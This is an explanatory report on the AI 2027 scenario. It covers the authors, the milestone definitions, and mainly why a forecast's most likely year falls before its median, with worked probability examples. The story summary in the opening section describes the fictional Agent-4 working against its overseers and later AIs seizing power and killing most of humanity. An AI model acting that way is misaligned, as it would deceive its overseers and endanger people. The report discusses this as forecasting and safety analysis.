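# The date in AI 2027: most likely year, median forecast and how the title was read

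## AI 2027, its authors and its milestones

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario that describes one way artificial intelligence could develop in the near future, in dated chapters that run from mid-2025 to 2030. In the story, an American company automates its programming, then its AI research, and soon afterwards has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of this happens in 2027. The authors published the story on its own website on 3 April 2025, with two alternative endings and five research supplements that contain quantitative forecasts.

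### The authors and their method

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. AI 2027 was its first major release, according to its *About Us* page. Much of his reputation as a forecaster came from an August 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT existed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo also got some predictions wrong. He had predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never came, according to Alexander, and had expected the export controls in mid-2024, though they arrived in late 2022.

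Eli Lifland, who did much of the work on the timing forecasts, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research organisation. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, specialised in chips and computing power. Alexander volunteered to rewrite their drafts in a livelier style and took no credit for the forecast itself. From outside this group, Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote the supplement on timelines, and the forecasting group FutureSearch supplied independent estimates.

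The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (group simulations of how the race to build advanced AI might go) and on comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said they aimed for a story as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. On the large questions, such as timing and whether the AIs would share human goals, the authors tried to write down roughly what they thought most likely. They had to invent the details. Lifland recalled putting a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% on the particular goals that the story's AIs end up with.

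The five supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff (the climb from automated coding to superintelligence), the goals of AI systems, and security. They contain most of the probabilities that show how confident the authors were, but Alexander remarked in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people had not noticed them. The authors did not simply calculate a date and then write a story around it. Lifland told AXRP that the computing forecast came early and went more or less straight into the story, while the timelines and takeoff supplements came later and mainly explain the team's reasoning. By then, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

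### The story

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By early 2026 OpenBrain's AI, Agent-1, lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In February 2027 China steals the successor, Agent-2. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which automates coding. The company runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times their normal speed, but other bottlenecks mean that algorithmic progress is only four times faster. In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and the company now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, a whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending,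 the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 follows in November, and AI 2027 dates superintelligence to December 2027. Human extinction comes only in mid-2030, after the AIs have won the trust of governments and built a robot economy that can run without people. They then kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to systems whose reasoning humans can read, which delays it by several months. Superintelligence arrives under human control in April 2028, after the year in the title, and humanity survives. Lifland gave AXRP several reasons for writing a second ending, including a worry that a single ending would make the authors look more confident than they were.

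Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix that the chapters through 2026 rely on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, but that prediction becomes much harder from 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research. During that year, the story's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors call this pace roughly their median guess and think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, which would turn one year into five years or about ten weeks. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercises in April 2027 of the story because that was the last point at which the authors felt their prediction was anywhere close to robust.

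### The milestones

"AI arrives in 2027" is too vague to forecast, so the authors defined a sequence of milestones. The April 2025 versions appear in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents a later forecasting model, which includes the milestones Automated Coder and TED-AI.

| Milestone | Definition | Date in the race ending |
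|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | An AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers on 5% of the computing budget | March 2027 |
| Automated Coder (AC) | The point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | None; the authors adopted it later |
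| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI; the April 2025 version also required 30 times the speed and the numbers | August or September 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None; the authors adopted it later |
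| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | An AI as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2027 |

AC is similar to SC but somewhat easier to reach, because it doesn't require thirtyfold speed. A SAR also needs what the authors call research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn the right lessons from them. TED-AI is the authors' working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that other people use more loosely. In the story, OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI, when its best human researchers can still contribute ideas that the AIs lack. The story reaches AGI nearer November by the stricter TED-AI standard.

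These are very different achievements, and fitting them into one year takes a strong assumption. Kokotajlo and Lifland first asked how long each step would take if humans did all the research on a fixed stock of computers. They gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, and otherwise a median of 4 years to get there. They guessed 19 years from a SAR to an AI vastly better than the best human researchers, and another 95 from there to ASI. They then estimated how much the AIs would speed up algorithmic progress compared with humans working alone: five times at SC, 25 times at SAR, and 2,000 times by ASI. A simulation in which the speedup grows along the way reduced the median time from SC to ASI to about one year.

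The ASI forecast therefore depends heavily on the guesses about acceleration. If SC arrives in March 2027, the median date for ASI is April 2028, but the authors' 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so someone could accept that coding will be automated in 2027 and still expect superintelligence decades later.

"The 2027 prediction" can refer to any of these milestones. When the host of AXRP asked why the scenario had superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked whether he meant AI better than the top human at every task, because the answer depended on the milestone.

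### Story date, model output, personal forecast and title

Even for a single milestone, 2027 may be a date in the story, a model's output, an author's own expectation, or just part of a title.

The scenario date for SC, for example, is March 2027. A scenario date is when an event happens in the story, and it has no probability attached. The *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that SC arrives in March 2027, so its forecast of April 2028 for ASI is conditional on that date.

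Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) reports results from two models. The first extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. Its median for SC was 2027 with both Lifland's and Jurkovic's inputs. The second starts from the year in which AI would master a test of research engineering, then adds time for skills the test leaves out, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made feedback. Its medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

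The forecasters all adjusted the model's output for what it left out. In April 2025, the medians of these all-things-considered forecasts were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, all later than 2027. Quoting a model's 2027 as Lifland's prediction therefore puts his median three years too early. His 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. In the *AI Futures Model* post of December 2025, he explained that he had pushed his date back to allow for unknown errors in the model, and by then 2030 looked more right to him than the model's 2028.

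Alexander subtitled his launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AIs rapidly improve AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but that 2027 was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. Most people would infer a much stronger claim from a year in a title. Alexander's explanation was public on launch day, though on his blog. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's front page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their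 medians were somewhat longer.

The modal year is the calendar year in which a forecaster thinks a milestone is most likely to be reached. The median arrival date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will have been reached. Both summarise the same forecast distribution, which is the set of probabilities the forecaster gives to every possible arrival date, including "never". The two can be years apart.

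Most of these distinctions do not fit in a headline. Six weeks after AI 2027 was published, for example, *The New York Times* ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the heading "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". This report compares what the authors claimed about 2027 with what readers took them to claim.

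## Why the most likely year comes before the median

Forecasts of a new technology are usually right-skewed, with a long tail of late dates. An AI that doesn't exist yet can't have a past arrival date, but it could arrive decades from now, or never. Those late possibilities make the median later without making any one late year especially likely. As an invented example, suppose that at the start of 2026 someone forecasts when an AI milestone will be reached.

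| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 17% | 42% |
| 2029 | 13% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| 2031 | 7% | 72% |
| 2032 | 5% | 77% |
| 2033–2040 | 13% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2027, since no other single year has as much as 20% of the probability. The 13% for 2033–2040 covers eight years, an average of less than 2% a year. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. That probability is 42% at the end of 2028 and 55% at the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029, around mid-August if the probability is spread evenly over that year.

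This forecaster's most likely year is 2027, even though she gives it only a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of that year. She should pick 2027 if she can win a bet only by naming the exact year, but August 2029, her median, if she wants to be as likely to guess too early as too late.

The mode also depends on how the years are grouped. In two-year periods starting with 2026, the most likely period is 2028–2029, with 30%, against 25% for 2026–2027. The median stays in August 2029 either way. The forecast has no mean, or probability-weighted average, because some of the last 10% belongs to "never", which has no date to average.

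Forecasts from large groups had the same shape when AI 2027 came out. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, shows AGI forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites that pool many people's predictions. Both curves peaked in 2027 or at its very end, and both had medians in 2031. MIRI pointed out that AGI is a different milestone from a Superhuman Coder, so these curves are not directly comparable with the forecasts behind AI 2027. They do show that a crowd can consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI and still think it will more likely than not take until the 2030s. When Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the modal year to the scenario's front page, they linked the words "somewhat longer" to a web page that explains right-skewed histograms.

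### How a median moves when nothing happens

Suppose 2026 and 2027 both pass without the milestone, and the forecaster learns nothing else. Those two years held 25% of her probability, so she divides each remaining entry by 0.75 to make them add up to 100%.

| Year of arrival | Forecast at the start of 2026 | Same forecast at the start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 17% | 22.7% |
| 2029 | 13% | 17.3% |
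| 2030 | 10% | 13.3% |
| 2031 | 7% | 9.3% |
| 2032 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 2033–2040 | 13% | 17.3% |
| Later or never | 10% | 13.3% |

The running total is now 40% at the end of 2029 and 53% at the end of 2030. The median has moved to around the end of September 2030, and the mode to 2028. The forecaster's median is now more than a year later, though she hasn't changed her mind about the technology. Her median wait has also shortened, from about 3.6 years at the start of 2026 to 2.75 years at the start of 2028.

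Most of that shift comes from 2027, her most likely year. When 2026 passes without arrival, her median moves only about two months, to late October 2029, because she had given that year just 5%. When 2027 also passes, the median moves another eleven months. In general, if F(t) is the chance she originally gave to arrival by date t, and t passes without arrival, her new median is the date at which her original running total reaches (1 + F(t))/2. Here that is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 62.5%, which falls during 2030 in the first table.

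So each year that passes without AGI moves the median later, unless other evidence points to an earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. Two years without AGI should have moved it slightly later. The size of the shift depends on the probability he had given to 2023 and 2024, and a record that mostly gives whole years could easily miss a shift of a few months.

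Forecasters also learn from what fails to happen. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from an AI safety research group, lowered the odds of fully automated AI research in the next few years. Its author had thought atypically fast progress in 2025 quite plausible and had not seen it. Most paths to full automation before 2028 now seemed to need a large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. The author granted that 2025 had also strengthened the case for extrapolating the trend in task length, which might raise the chance of full automation by 2033, but gave this less weight. Renormalising alone would have made each remaining year more likely, so lowering the odds for the next few years required evidence about the speed of progress.

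### The lognormal curve

A common way to describe a right-skewed wait is the lognormal distribution. Let T be the time from the forecast to the milestone. T is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability density at time t is then proportional to (1/t) × e^(−(ln t − μ)²/(2σ²)), and the three summary statistics have simple formulas:

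- mode = e^(μ−σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ+σ²/2)

The median wait is e^μ because half of the bell curve lies below μ. The peak comes earlier because the density includes a factor of 1/t, which is larger for short waits. (The logarithm of the density is a constant minus ln t minus (ln t − μ)²/(2σ²), and its slope is zero where ln t = μ − σ².) The mean comes last because a wait of fifty years counts fifty times as much in an average as a wait of one year.

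The size of the gaps depends only on σ, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is. The most likely wait is 78% as long as the median wait when σ is 0.5, and 37% as long when σ is 1. Two people can therefore agree on the most likely date but have very different medians because one is less sure.

The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, mid-August 2026) show this. Each forecaster gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an Automated Coder (AC), assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The 10% and 90% points of a bell curve lie 1.28 standard deviations from its middle, so each half of a forecast gives its own estimate of σ: the logarithm of the ratio between the waits until its two dates, divided by 1.28. The last two columns of the table, and the dates derived from them below, are this report's calculations,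 not the forecasters'.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% | σ from the early half | σ from the late half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 1.37 | 1.77 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

Kokotajlo's three dates are about 5, 15 and 44 months after mid-August 2026. A single lognormal fits them well because the intervals before and after the median give nearly the same σ. With a σ of 0.84, the mode is 15 × e^(−0.71), or about 7 months, which is March 2027. The mean is 15 × e^(0.35), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. Using 0.86 would move either date by less than two weeks. The mode, median and mean of this one forecast therefore span 14 months, and an article could quote any of them as "Kokotajlo's date".

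By calendar year, however, his mode and median are both 2027. The fitted curve gives 2027 about 47% and 2028 about 23%, and the median is in November 2027. The difference between the most likely year and the median year, which was important in April 2025, had disappeared for him by August 2026.

A lognormal fitted to the early half of Lifland's forecast has a σ of 1.1 and reaches 90% in 2040, thirty years before the date he gave. One fitted to the late half has a σ of 2. It peaks about three weeks after he made the forecast and gives a 24% chance of AC by June 2027, compared with the 10% he gave. No single lognormal can match all three of his dates, because his late tail is too heavy. His forecast can be read as a blend of two possibilities: current methods lead to AC within several years, or they fall short and AC takes decades.

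Some of this weight on late dates comes from distrust of the model. Brendan Halstead, Lifland's colleague at the AI Futures Project, explained in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that he cut the model's chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, because the original figures felt too confident. He and Kokotajlo disagree much more about how late AC might come than about how soon. Both gave a 10% chance of AC by January 2027, but their 90% dates are almost twenty years apart.

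A lognormal fitted only to the early half of Lifland's forecast gives 2027 about 18%, 2028 about 17% and 2029 about 12%, very close to the invented table. This is a rough reconstruction from two points, but it suggests that 2027 may still have been Lifland's most likely year for AC when his median was January 2030. His mean is nearly useless by comparison because it depends almost entirely on the shape of the tail. It would be in 2032 with the smaller σ and in 2051 with the larger one.

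### Median inputs and median outputs

The AI Futures Project's models can produce another date that is easy to mistake for a median. Each model has many uncertain inputs, and a forecaster gives a range of values for each. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value from each range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the model's median arrival date. It is quicker to run the model once with every input at its median. The project calls the result the "arrival date with median parameters" and notes that it sometimes differs significantly from the median of the simulations.

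If a forecast has only one uncertain input, and raising it always moves the date in the same direction, the median input gives the median date. Half of the possible inputs lie on each side of the median, so half of the resulting dates lie on each side of the date it gives. With two or more inputs, the date calculated from their medians can differ from the median date when the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

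For example, Lifland thinks AIs' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, will probably grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling will take less effort than the one before. He told AXRP that he gave this about a 90% chance in his newer model, with a wide range of possible strengths, up from 45% in the model published with AI 2027. He also said that people disagree wildly about how capable an automated coder needs to be. The strength of the speedup and the number of doublings still to go are therefore both uncertain.

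In a toy version, the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes r times as long as the last. If AC needs n more doublings, the wait is 6 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) months. Let r be 0.8, 0.9 or 1, and n be 5, 10 or 15, with all nine combinations equally likely. (The authors' real model measures progress in computing power adjusted for better algorithms, since months are a poor measure if investment slows down or AI speeds up research.)

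| Months until AC | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 20 | 27 | 29 |
| r = 0.9 | 25 | 39 | 48 |
| r = 1 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

A single run with the median inputs, an r of 0.9 and 10 doublings, gives 39 months. That is nine months later than the median of the nine simulations, which is 30 months, with four results below it and four above. When r is 0.8, the doublings shrink so fast that even an infinite number of them would take only 30 months, so the number AC needs hardly matters. When r is 1, every five extra doublings add another 30 months. The AXRP host, Daniel Filan, made a similar observation about the AI 2027 model: once the trend is shooting towards infinity, requiring a time horizon a thousand times longer adds very little time. Lifland agreed, but said it depends on how strong the superexponential is.

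The error can also go the other way. Suppose AC needs both better chips and better algorithms, and each is equally likely to take 2, 3 or 6 years. The run with median inputs gives 3 years. But in five of the nine combinations, at least one takes 6 years, so the median of the simulations is 6. If either were enough by itself, the median would be 2.

Lifland and colleagues published an actual single run in August 2026. Their simplest model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028, six months after the median of his all-things-considered forecast.

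Changing only the present-day uplift shows how a simple formula can produce a skewed forecast. Employees of the AI company Anthropic reported an average uplift of about 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would bring AC forward by eight months, to September 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04, from a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, would delay AC by almost two years, to April 2030.

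Sometimes the choice of method makes little difference. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated the improvement in AIs' research taste and got a date of July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on whether they accounted for uncertainty in the inputs. Two months is small next to the other uncertainties, but the toy examples show that nobody can assume in advance that the difference will be small. An all-things-considered forecast has no version with median parameters, because it is a person's final judgement and has no fixed list of inputs to set to their medians.

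### Why the most likely next step can lead to an unlikely date

The team wrote the story one period at a time. This method does not necessarily lead to either the mode or the median, though it sounds like a way to find the most likely story, and so the most likely date.

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. A writer who always chooses the more likely duration finishes after 15 months. If the steps are independent, there is only an 8% chance that all five will be quick. The most likely outcome is three quick steps and two slow ones, which takes 27 months, also the median. Each choice in the 15-month story is reasonable by itself, but together they make the story much too fast. Real delays make this worse, because a step can take many times longer than expected but cannot take less than zero time.

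But real steps are probably not independent. Lifland told AXRP that he saw a strong correlation between the time to full coding automation and the time from there to superintelligence. If coding automation arrives within a year, it must have taken relatively little extra computing power and algorithmic progress, and the later steps will probably take less too. In a version of the example with this correlation, there is a 60% chance that AI progress is easy, in which case each step is quick 80% of the time, and a 40% chance that it is hard, in which case each step is quick 30% of the time. A given step is still quick 60% of the time overall, but the chance of five quick steps rises from 8% to 20%. The most likely total falls to 21 months, while the median stays at 27. The 15-month story is more plausible than before, but it is still earlier than both the most likely total and the median.

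In autumn 2025, people in an online forum were comparing the scenario's early predictions with events, and someone wrote that AI 2027 was faster than the authors' mode. Lifland corrected this, saying that the story was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, which were mostly around 2027 or 2028. A reader replied that he had heard Kokotajlo use "mode" for the method of repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. He argued that this method would systematically produce dates that were too early if delays were right-skewed. Lifland answered that he had meant only the most likely year for a Superhuman Coder to arrive.

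Lifland thought the mode was not well defined for most other choices in the story, because it depends on how one groups the possibilities. If one divides an AI's possible goals finely enough, "well aligned with humans" can be more likely than any specific bad goal, even when the bad goals together are more likely. The authors therefore decided first that the AIs would be misaligned, then picked a particular goal. They handled algorithmic breakthroughs similarly. Any given breakthrough is unlikely in any given month, but the authors expected some to come before the Superhuman Coder, so they chose the ones they found most plausible.

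Another reader compared the problem to an image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black and is otherwise white. The most likely image is completely black, but almost every image generated this way is about 49% white. Lifland gave AXRP a similar example in 2026, with a 3% chance each month that something "super crazy" happens. A writer who picks the likelier option every month will never include such an event, although it is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once in two years. Lifland said the authors had tried to avoid this, but probably not hard enough, and perhaps should have included more surprises. He added that critics could then have pointed to each surprise as very unlikely.

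This objection is stronger against the story's events than against its year. Lifland told AXRP that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, so they had a rough date before they had most of the story's steps. They did not get 2027 by adding up the most likely length of each step.

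## How 2027 became the title year

Lifland and Kokotajlo began the first draft of what became AI 2027 in January 2024, fifteen months before publication. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote most of that draft, with a little help from Kokotajlo, but the year in which the story's AIs overtake humans came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was then 2027. The AI Futures Project has statements from him from around that time. In November 2023 he gave 2027 as his median for the automation of 99% of the jobs that people could then do fully remotely. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50%.

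Lifland's own median for AGI was 2038, according to a survey he filled in for a scenario workshop that January. The story he was drafting was set in 2027, eleven years before his median.

Lifland described Kokotajlo's reasoning to AXRP in 2026, from memory. AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress on a task with many steps, notice mistakes and change approach when stuck. Companies had done little training aimed at this ability, so a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. Kokotajlo also thought in 2024 that if trends continued, AIs would reach the top score on any existing benchmark by 2027, or perhaps 2026. Neither point shows how much work remains after an AI has mastered every existing test, and that question later became the main reason he moved his date.

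Two years later, Lifland was also unsure which milestone the 2027 median had referred to. He thought it was AGI, and that Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence might have been 2030. If so, the story's December 2027 date for superintelligence was already earlier than Kokotajlo's median when drafting began.

The authors treated their first version as practice and scrapped most of it, but the year did not change. For the takeoff in that version, they had used a simplified form of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which estimates how quickly AI progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the work. Larsen joined around the middle of 2024. Alexander, who started volunteering in October, wrote at launch that the project had begun "last summer", probably because he was counting from the second version.

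### The argument for 2028

In February 2025 Kokotajlo announced that his median forecast for AGI had moved to 2028, after more than two years at 2027. His main reason, among many, was the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. He suspected that he found it convincing because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

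The argument begins with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which human experts have also been scored. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic counted a score of 1.5, higher than about 95% of the human attempts, as mastery. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which predicted that AI would reach 1.5 sometime in 2026. They then listed what an AI with that score might still be unable to do, and the forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

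| Gap | What the AI must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Coding projects that take a person a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work on codebases of about 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
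| Specialisation | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Thirty times as many agents as engineers, each thirty times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide. Each estimate is right-skewed, so the median of the total is usually somewhat larger than the total of the medians. The model also shortens the wait, because it assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. (In December 2025 the authors noted that a bug had exaggerated this effect and made the model's median about nine months too early.)

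Kokotajlo had seen the approaching top benchmark scores as a sign that AGI was close. The argument accepted that AIs would soon master the benchmarks, but it could still move him to a later date because the gaps added about three to six years of work after that point, at the 2024 pace.

The same research moved Lifland in the opposite direction. His median had dropped to 2035 by mid-2024, at least partly, he thinks, because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. In December 2024 he lowered it to 2032, because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected and AIs were scoring higher on RE-Bench than he would have guessed. By publication it was 2031, and the gap between the two men's medians had narrowed from eleven years to three.

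### The forecasts at publication

With Lifland's inputs, the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave a median of 2028 for a Superhuman Coder (SC), and the simpler time-horizon model gave 2027. The 2027 result depended heavily on whether progress would accelerate.

A rough calculation with Lifland's median inputs shows how much the forecast depends on whether progress speeds up. In March 2025, the best AI could do tasks that take a person 15 minutes, with 80% reliability. Lifland thought an SC would need a horizon of ten years at the same reliability. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 times longer, or a little over 16 doublings. The horizon would reach ten years in about April 2031 if every doubling took four and a half months, or in about April 2028 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave these two possibilities 45% each and put the remaining 10% on a slowing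 trend. The model then added a few months for cost and speed, but it also assumed AI would speed up the research, which helped bring the median forward to 2027.

Lifland set his own median for a superhuman coder (SC) at 2030 rather than adopting either date, because the models might rest on confused reasoning, use a poor framework or leave out something important. He also thought other rules of thumb and alternative models pointed to later dates. Both models assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow AI down, and that no war, pandemic or supply problem would interrupt progress. He then added a year to get from SC to AGI.

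FutureSearch had similar doubts about forecasting with a model. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, it pointed out that even a well-defined coding project involves deciding which approach to try first, dividing the work among agents and combining the results. A forecaster working within a fixed framework can easily miss these steps.

The following medians are on record for April 2025.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Where it appears |
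|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | His announcement in February 2025 |
| Lifland | SC | 2030 | The timelines supplement |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | An online comment and the project's later record |
| Jurkovic | SC | 2028 | The timelines supplement |
| Jurkovic | AGI | Second half of 2028 | An online comment that appears to be his |
| FutureSearch | SC | 2033 | The timelines supplement |
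| Alexander and other team members | Intelligence explosion | Later 2020s or early 2030s | Alexander's launch post |

Alexander did not give separate figures for Larsen or Dean. Jurkovic's AGI date comes from the discussion under MIRI's commentary. The commentary had suggested that he might be the only person associated with AI 2027 who expected events to move as fast as they do in the story. Jurkovic replied that he didn't expect this either, though the story's progress in AI capabilities was close to his most likely timeline.

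A median does not show how much probability a forecaster gave to 2027 itself. Kokotajlo later put his chance of arrival by the end of that year at about 40%. In an online comment, Lifland recalled Kokotajlo's figure for AGI as 50% and gave his own as 20–25%. A 50% chance by the end of 2027 would put the median at the end of that year, so 40% fits better with the 2028 median Kokotajlo had announced in February.

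Alexander's phrase "80th percentile fast scenario" implies a 20% chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2027, which is close to Lifland's figure. Kokotajlo, whose view the story was supposed to express, put the chance about twice as high.

### Why the authors kept 2027

After Kokotajlo changed his median, the authors considered delaying the story's events by about a year. Kokotajlo later compared memories with Lifland and explained that they decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of extra time without changing the story's implications. They would have done it if the timelines work had persuaded them that 2027 was no longer plausible. On launch day, Alexander explained to Astral Codex Ten readers that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that "it would be annoying to change".

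Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or near the most likely one. The timelines supplement made the same claim for all its model-based forecasts.

The point about implications is convincing for a one-year delay, because a government that should prepare for superintelligence in 2027 should also prepare for it in 2028. It is less convincing for Lifland's median of 2031, which would leave four more years to pass laws, improve security or do safety research. The authors' answer, as Lifland later wrote, was that AI 2027 was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. The authors had few strong disagreements, and Kokotajlo's co-authors found 2027 plausible enough to be happy to help.

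Looking back, Lifland thought it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's, which for AGI would have meant 2029 or 2030. He hadn't really considered it at the time, because 2027 seemed plausible enough to him and Kokotajlo was leading the project. He may also have given some weight to warning people that things could get crazy very soon, but he wasn't sure this affected the decision. He said the team had not explicitly considered whether an earlier date would spread better.

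One reader offered a different explanation, comparing the story to a project plan. Someone who expects a project to take six months might list only four months of steps and leave two for delays, both expected and unexpected. On this view, 2027 is the date if things go roughly as expected, and the later medians include the unexpected delays. The authors didn't arrive at the date this way. When they started writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, which already included his allowance for delays. The comparison may still be a useful way to read the finished story.

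Lifland also defended using the mode in general. He was comfortable with any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast, as long as the authors were open about it. By this standard 2027 was acceptable for both men, but so were many other years, since Lifland's 80% range for SC ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The standard therefore depends mainly on openness, which was also much easier to provide than a change to the story's dates. Changing the dates would have meant rewriting a near-final draft, whereas the sentence about modes and medians that the authors added to the front page in November 2025 is only 17 words long.

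### What readers could see on publication day

The title was the most visible statement about timing. Below it, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". Strictly, the "best guess" was about the course of events, not the year. But a reader who saw those words under a title containing a year, followed by chapters covering 2027 month by month, could easily have concluded that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027.

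AI 2027 also includes plenty of caveats. It describes its story as one of many possible futures and calls the task impossible, like trying to predict how a third world war in 2027 would go. The foreword to a July 2025 copy of the PDF edition calls much of the story "guesswork". Readers could learn from these caveats that the date might be wrong, but not that the authors thought it was more likely to be too early than too late. They needed to know this to understand the title, and it was harder to find.

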